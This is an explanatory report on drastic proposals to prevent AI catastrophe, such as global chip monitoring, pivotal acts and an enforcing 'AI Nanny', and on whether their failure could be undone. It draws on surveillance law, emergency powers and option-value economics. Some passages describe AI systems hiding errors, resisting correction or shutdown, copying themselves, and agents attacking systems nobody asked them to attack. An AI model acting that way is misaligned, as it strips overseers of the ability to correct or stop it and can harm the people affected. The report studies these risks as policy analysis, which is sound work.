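# AI safety proposals whose own failure could be irreversible, and how to judge them

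## How a safety measure can become a permanent disaster

Many AI researchers and developers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and that humanity might get only one chance to prevent it. Some proposals for doing so are drastic, such as monitoring the world's powerful AI chips, having one developer or government stop all the others, or setting a single AI to keep other AIs harmless. A measure strong enough to do any of these things is hard to resist, so it may also be hard to remove. If it turns out badly, humanity may be unable to undo it.

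The worry starts with superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at all, or nearly all, mental tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. How dangerous a superintelligence would be depends largely on its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues what its designers or users intend. If a manager asks a bookkeeping program to make the accounts balance and it invents a payment, the program is misaligned, but an auditor will probably catch the error and a programmer will fix it. If a superintelligence could hide its errors and resist correction, perhaps no one could catch or fix them.

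Building such systems takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A home laptop can run a small language model but comes nowhere near being able to train a leading one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the compute used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Many proposals start from the chips because training depends on them and because a warehouse full of processors is much harder to hide than a new method, which can fit on a memory stick.

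A change is irreversible if it can't be undone, or if undoing it would take so much time or so many resources that it would be useless. An ancient forest will grow back several centuries after loggers fell it, but that is too late for the people who lived off it. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, good or bad, becomes able to sustain itself for a very long time. The standard keyboard layout is a mild example, because typists learn it when manufacturers sell it, and manufacturers sell it because typists have learned it. A more worrying, political example is a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that no one can effectively oppose. A well-functioning state comes close to this within its borders, where no gang or company can overrule it. A singleton would have that position over the whole planet, with no foreign power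 to defeat it and nowhere for dissidents to flee.

### Losses short of extinction

Philosophers call the worst possible outcomes of new technologies, such as human extinction, existential catastrophes. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds a definition based on extinction alone too narrow, because people who study these risks worry just as much about some outcomes that leave humans alive. One is a war or pandemic after which the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation. Another is an oppressive totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live badly. Greaves therefore considers a broader definition, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately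 but painlessly.

If V is the value of the best possible future, extinction now loses all of V. An event that leaves a fraction f of that value intact loses (1 − f)V. For a permanent tyranny, f may be close to zero, and if most lives under it were worse than no life at all, f would be negative and the loss larger than V. The loss from a permanent ban on a beneficial technology can be measured the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a permanent ban on AI would withhold those cures from this generation and every later one. Whether that loss is a large fraction of V depends on how much of the best possible future needs AI, which no one knows.

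These losses are of one kind, but ethical theories disagree about their relative size. On a totalist view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is enormously bad because it removes all the people who would have come later. Greaves notes that the implications of "person-affecting" views are less clear. These views consider how events affect particular people, and may find little loss in people never coming to exist. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering are also less likely to imply that extinction is bad. Yet people who hold such views will probably still count a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe, and some of them must consider it worse than extinction. *Existential risk is badly named*, an essay on a forum of the effective altruism movement, however, separates extinction risks from "stagnation risks", in which humanity survives but permanently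 loses most of its potential. It argues that preventing extinction is a priority on most ethical and empirical views, while the priority of preventing stagnation is more open to question. A proposer therefore cannot call a measure's worst outcome minor just because everyone would survive it, and an opponent cannot assume that a one per cent risk of tyranny cancels a one per cent cut in the risk of extinction.

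On Greaves's account, most of the loss in an existential catastrophe is spread over the whole future rather than contained in the event itself. The day governments sign a treaty or engineers switch on an enforcement system could therefore be the day of the catastrophe, even if no one is hurt, and no one alive at the time could be sure of it. Greaves imagines an observer just after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks permanent. There is still some chance that the regime will soon fall, and if it does, the takeover was never an existential catastrophe in this sense. An alternative definition uses the loss of expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability. Anyone judging a proposal in advance has only probabilities to go on, so they have to use something like this second definition.

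### Three families of proposal

The first family of proposals is worldwide monitoring of AI chips. Governments would agree on who may use large amounts of compute and for what, keep count of the chips, inspect data centres and punish violators. This could work even if no one ever learned how to align a superintelligence, because no one would be allowed to build one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case for surveillance on this scale in his "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future discovery may by default devastate civilisation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast by the research group AI Futures Project, calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would need a way to check compliance like this. In the worst case, a despotic government or alliance takes control of an inspection and enforcement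 system that already operates in every country.

One developer or state could also take decisive action without an agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, described the best-known version, which he calls a pivotal act. This is a single large action, usually taken with the help of AI, that is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. His toy example is an aligned AI that melts all the world's GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs. The reasoning is that a well-behaved AI in one laboratory doesn't stop a careless laboratory elsewhere from building a dangerous one, so someone has to stop all of them. A state might attempt the same by sabotaging or bombing foreign data centres, or by racing to a lead that no rival could contest. Such an action could start a major war. Even if it succeeded, it could leave whoever carried it out able to override everyone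 else.

The third family of proposals gives a single aligned AI a permanent enforcement role instead of relying on a single act. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketched such a system in 2012 and called it an "AI Nanny". MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, and reject, a common but looser version of the idea, in which humanity either fails to align AI and loses everything, or succeeds and then uses AI to solve all its other problems. The worst failure is a small alignment mistake that the designers notice after handing over control, when the AI blocks their corrections as effectively as it blocks its rivals.

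### Three kinds of failure

A measure may simply not work. Inspectors may miss a hidden data centre, or a strike may destroy only half of the chips and the survivors may rebuild in secret. The AI catastrophe that the measure was meant to prevent is then still possible, and people who thought they were protected may have stopped preparing for it. Voluntary or loosely enforced measures are the most likely to fail this way. In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI is harder to coordinate on than nuclear weapons were, partly because compliance is harder to verify and entry is cheaper.

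A safety measure can work as intended and still be abused, because the power to stop dangerous AI projects is also the power to stop a competitor's project or an opposition party's. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI. Amodei names two groups that might take over this way. The first is authoritarian governments, above all China's, which already runs what he calls "a high-tech surveillance state". The second is his own industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves".

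A safety measure can also work as intended, run by honest people, and still prove impossible to end once it is no longer needed. Suppose that researchers solve alignment forty years into a worldwide ban on unlicensed AI development. The ban might stay in place anyway, because the inspectorate employs a hundred thousand people, the few licensed firms like having no competition, and no politician wants to be the one who lifted it too early. The problem is more direct if an AI system enforces the ban. Its designers would want it to resist being switched off, since otherwise the first reckless government would switch it off, but it may then also resist a careful government that has good reason to end the ban.

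Fixing the first kind of failure usually makes the other two more likely. If a monitoring system misses violations, the natural response is to add more inspectors, wider powers and harsher penalties, each of which makes the system more attractive for a tyrant to seize and harder to dismantle. This is the main reason a measure's effectiveness alone is a poor guide to whether anyone should try it.

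### Why the question is live in late 2026

For years this debate was about thought experiments, but AI is now progressing faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how well public models do the kinds of work that go into building better AI. It finds that the models are improving fast and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, drawing on this assessment, now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress, a company would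 do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Outsiders cannot check much of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in more than one way.

Calls to slow down now come from inside the laboratories. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. In September Amodei called for a slowdown outright, citing AI's growing role in building its own successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer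 systems that no one had asked them to attack. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. Neither appeal goes nearly as far as a pivotal act or a world inspectorate, but someone would still have to hold the power to slow everyone down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

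Some of the people who follow these developments most closely think hesitation is now the greater danger. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave the world in an extremely bad position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that if AI takes over its own development this quickly, everyone will probably die, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or that some bottleneck may intervene. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented on the July statement: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." People who hold this position usually reason that those living under a bad regime might one day reform it, whereas extinction would leave no one to repair anything.

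Others fear the strong measures more. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He now supports slowing down, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, because the benefits are great and because he thinks safe AI is possible. He has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, so his arguments should be examined rather than dismissed. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* makes a more general case against Bostrom's surveillance. It argues that dangerous technologies have a range of possible antidotes, and that one discovery can reduce the danger of another. If so, a regime that froze research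 would also prevent the discovery of antidotes. This argument is persuasive where there is time to develop an antidote, but weaker against a superintelligence that might leave no time, unless existing AI systems can provide the defence, as Amodei hopes.

The two camps disagree about how likely catastrophe is without a strong measure, and about whether a milder one would be enough. They also disagree, less openly, about whether a bad regime could be undone. The belief that survivors can reform a tyranny is based on past tyrannies, which had foreign enemies, mortal rulers and soldiers who could refuse to fire. A singleton with AI police might have none of these, in which case the difference in reversibility between tyranny and catastrophe would shrink or disappear.

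Rapid AI progress makes waiting dangerous, but it would also leave governments only a few weeks to design an institution that might last for centuries. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this time pressure by imagining the last hundred years of history compressed into ten. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

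## Checking whether a measure, or a delay, can be undone

When Kennedy's advisers compared a naval blockade of Cuba with an air strike, one point in favour of the blockade was that the navy could lift it the next morning. Most proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe are harder to sort. A law or a machine may have an off switch that no one is entitled to use, or that no one thinks of using until it has stopped working. Anyone judging a proposal can get a long way with five questions:

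1. What would persist after the measure ended on paper?
2. Who could end it?
3. Would they notice in time that it should end?
4. Would they still have the power to act?
5. What would ending it cost?

An emergency law with an expiry date is a useful practice case because it looks about as reversible as a strong measure can be. Suppose that after a series of bombings, a parliament lets the police hold suspects for a month without charge, and the law expires after two years unless parliament renews it.

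The power to detain ends on the expiry date, but the police keep the files they compiled and the units they set up, and people who lost their jobs while in detention don't get them back. Parliament can end the law by voting against renewal or by not voting at all. The expiry date therefore means that supporters need a majority to keep the law, whereas opponents would otherwise need one to repeal it.

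Noticing that the law should end is harder. If no bombs go off for two years, the police will say that the law is working and its critics will say that the danger has passed. Both explanations fit, and most of the evidence that could decide between them is in police files. An AI measure would have this problem too, since a decade without an AI catastrophe looks the same whether the measure prevented one or no one was about to cause one.

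Parliament's keeping its power to act depends on free elections and independent courts, which the law itself can affect. A government that can hold people for a month without charge can hold opposition organisers for the month before an election. Ending the law would cost little money but would be politically difficult, because a member who votes against renewal will take the blame for the next bomb.

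To end a measure, someone must have the authority to end it, notice in time, and still be able to act. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that someone has the authority, an 80 per cent chance that this person notices in time, and a 70 per cent chance that they can then enforce the decision. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent, which is much lower than any of the separate chances. Even if all three conditions are met, the person may decide that ending the measure isn't worth it.

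### Laws with expiry dates

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers to investigate terrorism and put expiry dates, known as sunset clauses, on some of them. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) describes two of these temporary powers. One let investigators use "roving" wiretaps without specifying the phone or place as exactly in advance as before. The other, Section 215, let them demand "any tangible thing" and lowered the standard for getting it. In 2004 Congress added a third temporary power, which made it easier to investigate suspected foreign terrorists with no known link to a terrorist group or foreign state.

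Congress renewed all three powers several times (Congressional Research Service, 2020). In 2013 the press revealed that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect phone records in bulk. When the powers next came up for renewal, in 2015, they lapsed for a day before Congress extended them to 2020 with new limits. The deadline gave Congress an occasion to restrict the programme, but the public had learned about it from a leak.

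In March 2020 the House of Representatives left town without passing the Senate's latest extension, and the powers expired. The digital rights group EFF warned then that the lapse might not be final, since Congress had revived the same powers after they lapsed in 2015. Two months later the Senate voted 80 to 16 to restore them until December 2023, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020). The bill still had to pass the House, and a year after the lapse Liu still listed the powers as expired. When the powers expired, the affected sections went back to their wording of 25 October 2001, the day before the PATRIOT Act took effect, according to a letter to two senators in the Department of Justice's files. But an exception kept the powers available for investigations that had already begun.

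Another lapse, in June 2026, changed even less. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American providers without a warrant. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, noted on its last day that it had never expired before. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames President Trump for tying renewal to a voting bill that he couldn't pass, while CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) points to Democrats' objections to his choice of intelligence chief. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continued because a court approves the programme's scope for a year at a time, and the law lets agencies keep collecting until the current approval,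 granted in March, runs out. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the power. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that two senior Democrats were pushing for renewal before the newly elected members took their seats.

A handful of powers in one country is too small a sample to estimate how often expiring powers are renewed. Still, the PATRIOT Act powers did end, after more than eighteen years, and without a sunset clause they would probably still be in force. The lapses in 2020 and 2026 happened because supporters of renewal failed to agree on a bill, not because Congress concluded that a power was no longer needed. The same kind of deadlock could end an AI measure that had outlived its use, but it could also end a ban that was still preventing a catastrophe. Expiry clauses therefore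 need careful design, which this report covers later.

### States of emergency

A state of emergency usually goes further than a wiretap law, because it lets a head of government bypass some of the normal limits on power. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The paper's first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59 per cent. That difference is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than the exact figure.

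The two researchers explained the earlier version's method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They compared 54 cases in which country experts judged that a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down with records of declared emergencies, allowing for influences such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy went on to collapse in 86 per cent of cases.

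The headline percentages are relative. If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, a 75 per cent increase would raise that to 3.5 per cent, so most emergencies would still pass without serious damage. A correlation also can't establish that the emergency caused the decline. An elected leader who already means to dismantle democracy has a strong reason to declare an emergency, and Lührmann and Rooney themselves compared emergencies to a fever, a symptom that may also make the illness worse. The crisis that prompted the emergency could also be to blame. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways in which terrorist attacks might weaken a democracy: emergency powers, a growing apparatus of repression, and a more populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two are the greater danger.

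Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* helps to separate these explanations. It examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found no link between natural disasters and democratic decline, but did find one for emergencies that governments declared over man-made domestic events. If emergency powers in themselves damaged democracy, some decline should follow earthquakes and floods too. Perhaps it doesn't because everyone can see when a flood is over, whereas a government can claim for years that conspirators are still at large. Disaster powers may also be narrower, which could explain some of the difference. An AI emergency would probably be more like a conspiracy than a flood, since people would disagree about whether the danger was real and whether it had passed.

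Peltz also found that abuse is less likely where there is an independent high court, where opposition parties can investigate the government, and where the emergency provisions are well designed. Whether anyone could still end a measure depends on these institutions and rules. On this evidence, a temporary power is fairly safe in a country whose courts and opposition were strong beforehand. The finding gives little reassurance about a worldwide measure, which would have no established high court above it.

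The effects of emergency measures can outlast the emergency. After a failed coup in 2016, the Turkish government used emergency decrees to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and close 1,500 civil groups. Lifting the emergency would not by itself have reopened a newspaper or rehired a judge. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government combined emergency measures with a constitutional change in 2018 and 2019 to revoke the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, a permanent change made partly with temporary powers. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* reports that in March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely because of Covid-19. Lührmann and Rooney add that voting such a leader out may not be enough to restore the old limits on power, because successors have less reason to restore them while they are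 still securing their own position.

### Surveillance and the lifespan of dictatorships

If a tyrant takes control of a measure, citizens would have to be the ones to end it, and their chances depend partly on how closely the regime can watch them. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, cite an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens. Few dictatorships could build a spy network on that scale. Software now does much of the same work with far fewer people, and a government can buy it from abroad.

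To find out whether this keeps dictators in power, the three political scientists combined six expert ratings into an index of digital repression. The ratings cover practices including internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring. They compared each dictatorship's score with what happened there the following year, from 2001 to 2017. When a regime's score rose by one unit, a little more than the standard deviation, the yearly chance of at least one protest against it fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 per cent. Torture and political killing also increased as digital repression rose, so these regimes were apparently using digital tools to choose whom to torture or kill.

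Protests brought down 23 per cent of the dictatorships that fell in those years and coups only 9 per cent, so a tool that prevents protests ought to make dictatorships last longer. At first sight it does. Frantz and colleagues found that, across regimes, an extra unit of digital repression was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 3.7 per cent. If those risks stayed constant, a regime's expected remaining life would rise from 27 years to about 42, and its chance of surviving another 50 years would double from about 15 to 30 per cent. That would be terrible for the people living there, but the regime would still be far from permanent.

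The result is fragile, however. When the same regime increased its digital repression, the estimated effect on its safety was close to zero and statistically insignificant. The difference between regimes also lost significance under two other standard statistical methods. One explanation is that secure governments can afford more surveillance, in which case surveillance would be a result of their security. Another is that 41 collapses in 17 years were too few to detect a real effect.

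The data also end in 2017, so every dictatorship in them still had the ordinary weaknesses that advanced AI might remove. The study doesn't support the claim that surveillance already makes tyranny permanent, but it can't show that a worldwide system enforced by AI could be undone.

### The same questions for doing nothing

A government that waits also loses options, because conditions change in the meantime. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they came to see it as too dangerous. He considers a regime that would ban training runs above a compute threshold and monitor large clusters of chips to check compliance. He lists fifteen developments that could make this regime infeasible and grades each by how hard it would be to reverse.

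| Barnett's grade | How governments could lose the option of restraining AI |
|---|---|
| Reversible (4) | Someone learns to evade chip monitoring; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse international inspections; leaders are unwilling to enforce the rules |
| Difficult to reverse (6) | Governments lose track of existing chips; chip production spreads beyond a few traceable factories; developers learn to train dangerous models across many small sites; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI or strongly supports it; power spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war |
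| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | Better methods keep reducing the compute that training needs; a new kind of AI makes compute limits obsolete; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases an AI that can sustain and copy itself without human help |

Refusing inspections is a political decision that politicians can reverse. Barnett's precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. He doubts that today's leaders would accept anything similar for AI, but a serious scare might persuade them.

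Losing track of chips is harder to repair. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, where inspectors could find it. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, and a state that expects a ban might hoard chips before it takes effect. Finding them would require the cooperation of the governments that hid them. Barnett grades this as difficult to reverse, but writes that if chips spread widely enough the change "might be effectively irreversible".

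He thinks that training a catastrophically dangerous model, or one that could help to build a dangerous successor, is almost impossible to undo. The developer can delete such a model but can't prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Ordinary training leaves copies on many separate chips and saves more along the way, and the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may run on just a few, so inspectors would have to watch even small clusters of chips all over the world to keep anyone from using it.

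Improvements in training methods are also irreversible, because no one can make researchers forget them. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the slow end of that range, a model that now takes 10,000 chips to train would need only one after about eight years, and at the fast end after a little over two. Progress may not continue that steadily, but the width of the range alone makes it hard to say how long governments could safely wait.

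The grades are also less separate than they look in a table. Barnett marks eight of the other fourteen developments as possible direct causes of someone training a catastrophically dangerous model, and he calls two of those eight reversible. A government that turns inspectors away can invite them back a year later, but that is too late if one of its laboratories has already trained such a model. A mistake of this kind is therefore reversible only for a limited and unknown time.

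This is why doing nothing does badly on whether anyone would notice in time. Barnett sees no clear "points of no return". No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone has trained it. For now, the United States and China could plausibly build an agreement and bring in their allies, but they would have less authority to act if more countries became leading AI powers. Acting also becomes harder as businesses and armies come to depend on AI. For the worst case, in which a dangerous AI spreads by itself, Barnett cites a study by the research organisation RAND of desperate remedies such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He thinks even these might fail.

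All fifteen grades are Barnett's own judgement, and he gives no rule for assigning them and no estimate of how long a reversal would take. He also works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which favours a halt to the development of superintelligence, so he has a reason to think that time to halt development is running out. A less sympathetic judge would probably agree with some of his grades, because they depend on how easily people copy software and how rarely they forget a discovery. Others are speculative, as he admits about the new kind of AI that would make compute limits obsolete. Even a correct grade measures only how hard it would be to recover the option of restraint. If advanced AI turned out to be safe without restraint, losing that option would do very little harm.

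Barnett recommends much less than a halt. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, require reports on what AI systems can do, and begin talks between the United States and China. He calls the cost relatively small, but the same five questions apply to these steps as to any other measure. By his own account, the infrastructure for slowing or steering AI is largely the same as the infrastructure for stopping it, so a government that builds it to keep its options open has already built much of a compute regime. One of his proposals is for chips that work only while they securely report their location. A later government could drop that requirement for new chips by changing a rule, though it would also have to unlock the chips already in use. That would be inconvenient, but probably easier than finding millions of chips that no one had counted.

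## Weighing one irreversible risk against another

Taking drastic measures against AI can be a permanent mistake, and so can holding off. Environmental economists have studied such choices since the 1970s. For example, a power company that fits scrubbers to its chimneys can't get the money back if acid rain turns out to be harmless, but if the company waits and acid rain turns out to be harmful, some lakes downwind may never recover.

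In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that irreversible damage is a reason to protect the environment early. Felling a forest now, for example, gives up the choice of whether to fell it next year. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known its option value, and an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves it out. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, added that the policy can be irreversible too, which is a reason to wait, because a society that hasn't yet paid for pollution scrubbers can still decide not to. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing*, which models both effects at once, also finds that one favors acting early and the other favors waiting. Which effect is stronger depends on the numbers in each case.

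### A pollution example

Pindyck imagines a society that emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it stays in the environment, and about 2 per cent of the accumulated pollution decays each year. Ending all emissions would have a one-time cost of $2 billion. In ten years the damage per ton will either fall to $10 or rise to $30, with equal probability, and stay there. Future sums are discounted at 4 per cent a year.

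The society could end emissions now for $2 billion, or wait ten years and pay only if the damage rises to $30. An ordinary analysis leaves out the option to wait and compares acting now with never acting. Acting now would prevent $2.5 billion in damage, so on that analysis the society should pay at once.

If the society waits ten years, there is an even chance that it will never have to pay the $2 billion. Two billion dollars in ten years' time is worth $1.34 billion today, and half of that is $0.67 billion, so acting now costs $1.330 billion more than waiting. Acting now prevents ten years of pollution, which would do $0.824 billion of damage. It also prevents the later pollution that the society would have accepted if the damage had fallen to $10, which is worth another $0.419 billion. The total benefit is $1.243 billion, which is $87 million less than the extra cost, so waiting is better.

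Small changes to the example reverse the answer:

| Case | Extra cost of acting now ($ billion) | Extra benefit of acting now ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollution decays at 1 per cent a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Society can recover 90 per cent of the policy's cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |
| Damage will be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |

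When pollution lingers, each year of delay does more lasting harm, so acting early is better. If a society can recover most of a policy's cost, acting now costs less. The benefit of acting now also falls, because the society would drop the policy if the damage turned out to be low, and pollution would resume. But the benefit falls by less than the cost, so a reversible policy is worth adopting sooner than an equally good irreversible one.

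On these figures, though, acting now is better only if the society can recover at least three quarters of the cost. If it can recover less than 62.5 per cent, the chance to reverse is worth nothing, because the harm from renewed pollution would outweigh the refund. By the same logic, a government that could dismantle only half of an inspection regime might be little better off than one that could dismantle none of it.

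In the last row of the table, the average expected damage is still $20, but greater uncertainty makes waiting much more attractive. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the news in year ten is bad, the society ends up with the policy whether or not it waited, so the case for waiting depends on how much it would regret having paid for the policy if the news is good. For AI, this means that wide disagreement among experts is not by itself a reason to act early, as long as it will still be possible to act after bad news.

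### Where the comparison with AI fails

That condition is much safer to assume for scrubbers than for AI. In Pindyck's example, the policy costs the same in year ten and works just as well. Barnett's fifteen developments, from smuggled chips to cheaper training methods, are reasons to expect that a later halt to AI would cost more and work less well. Even a 15 per cent chance that ending emissions would no longer be possible in year ten would make acting now the better choice on the original figures.

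News about pollution also arrives on a known date whether or not anyone acts. No one knows when decisive evidence about the danger of superintelligence will arrive, and it might be the catastrophe itself. Some of the evidence may be impossible to get without building the dangerous systems, in which case a ban would delay reassuring evidence as well as alarming evidence.

The example also has a single decision-maker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. A benevolent planner would consider the ruin of both developers before allowing either to deploy its system. In the race, the developer who is more worried about the danger, and about its rival's weaker safeguards, has more reason to go faster. Waiting has little option value for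 a developer whose rival can decide first. A worldwide agreement would restore some of that value, which is one of the main arguments for such an agreement.

The biggest difference is that a drastic AI measure might turn into a tyranny, while the society in the example risks only wasting $2 billion. The comparison for AI therefore has to include two chances of permanent disaster.

### Adding up two permanent losses

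Let r be the target risk, meaning the chance of an AI catastrophe if no one adopts the measure. Let e be the measure's effectiveness, the share of that risk it removes. Let c be the chance that the measure turns into a disaster of its own, such as a dictatorship that controls the inspectors, and v the chance that someone undoes this disaster in time. The chance that the measure causes a *lasting* disaster is then

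k = c × (1 − v)

and the total risk of a permanent disaster of either kind is

k + (1 − k) × r × (1 − e).

The second part is the AI risk that remains if the measure doesn't become a permanent disaster. The factor (1 − k) stops the sum from counting two permanent disasters in the same future.

Suppose, for illustration, that the target risk is 10 per cent, the measure removes 80 per cent of it, and the measure has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If no one could undo that disaster, the total risk would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 11.8 per cent, which is worse than the 10 per cent risk of doing nothing. If there were an even chance of undoing the disaster in time, k, the chance of a disaster that is not undone, would be 5 per cent and the total risk 6.9 per cent. The measure reduces the total risk only if k is below about 8.2 per cent, which here requires a chance of more than about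 18 per cent of undoing the disaster.

Making the measure more reversible would help more here than making it more effective. If it removed all of the target risk but no one could ever undo its failure, the total would still be 10 per cent, no better than doing nothing. With an even chance of undoing a failure, the measure would be worth having even if it removed only about half of the target risk. Stricter enforcement that raised effectiveness from 80 to 90 per cent would be worthwhile only if it added less than about one percentage point to k.

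These results depend heavily on the target risk. With the same 80 per cent effectiveness, the break-even k is 0.8 per cent for a target risk of 1 per cent and 44 per cent for a target risk of 50 per cent. Two people who agree on how dangerous a world inspectorate would be could therefore still disagree about whether to build one, because they estimate the target risk differently.

The formula also assumes that a measure that goes wrong and is then corrected still gives its full protection. If overthrowing a despotic inspectorate meant losing the inspections as well, the total in the second case would be 7.3 per cent instead of 6.9. The difference is small here but would be larger if the target risk were higher. In addition, r and c have to cover the same time period. An inspectorate with a 0.5 per cent chance each year of falling into the wrong hands has about a 22 per cent chance of doing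 so within fifty years, so an annual risk that looks negligible may be too high for a permanent institution.

So far the two disasters have counted as equally bad. If they aren't, the measure's disaster needs a weight, w, which is 1 if it is exactly as bad as the AI catastrophe, less if it is milder and more if it is worse. The expected loss, measured in AI catastrophes, is then

w × k + (1 − k) × r × (1 − e).

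If the AI catastrophe is extinction and the measure's disaster is a tyranny that leaves a fraction f of the future's value, then w, the badness of the disaster relative to the catastrophe, is 1 − f. If no one could undo the disaster, the measure is worth having only if w is below about 0.82. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction would therefore accept the measure, since its expected loss is 6.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for doing nothing. If they thought tyranny was twice as bad as extinction, they would reject the measure even if the disaster had a 50 per cent chance of being undone, because the expected loss would be 11.9 per cent.

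### What delay costs people alive now

Both formulas count only disasters and leave out what people lose if a measure works as intended and superintelligence arrives decades later, or never. Bostrom (2026) tries to estimate this loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease.

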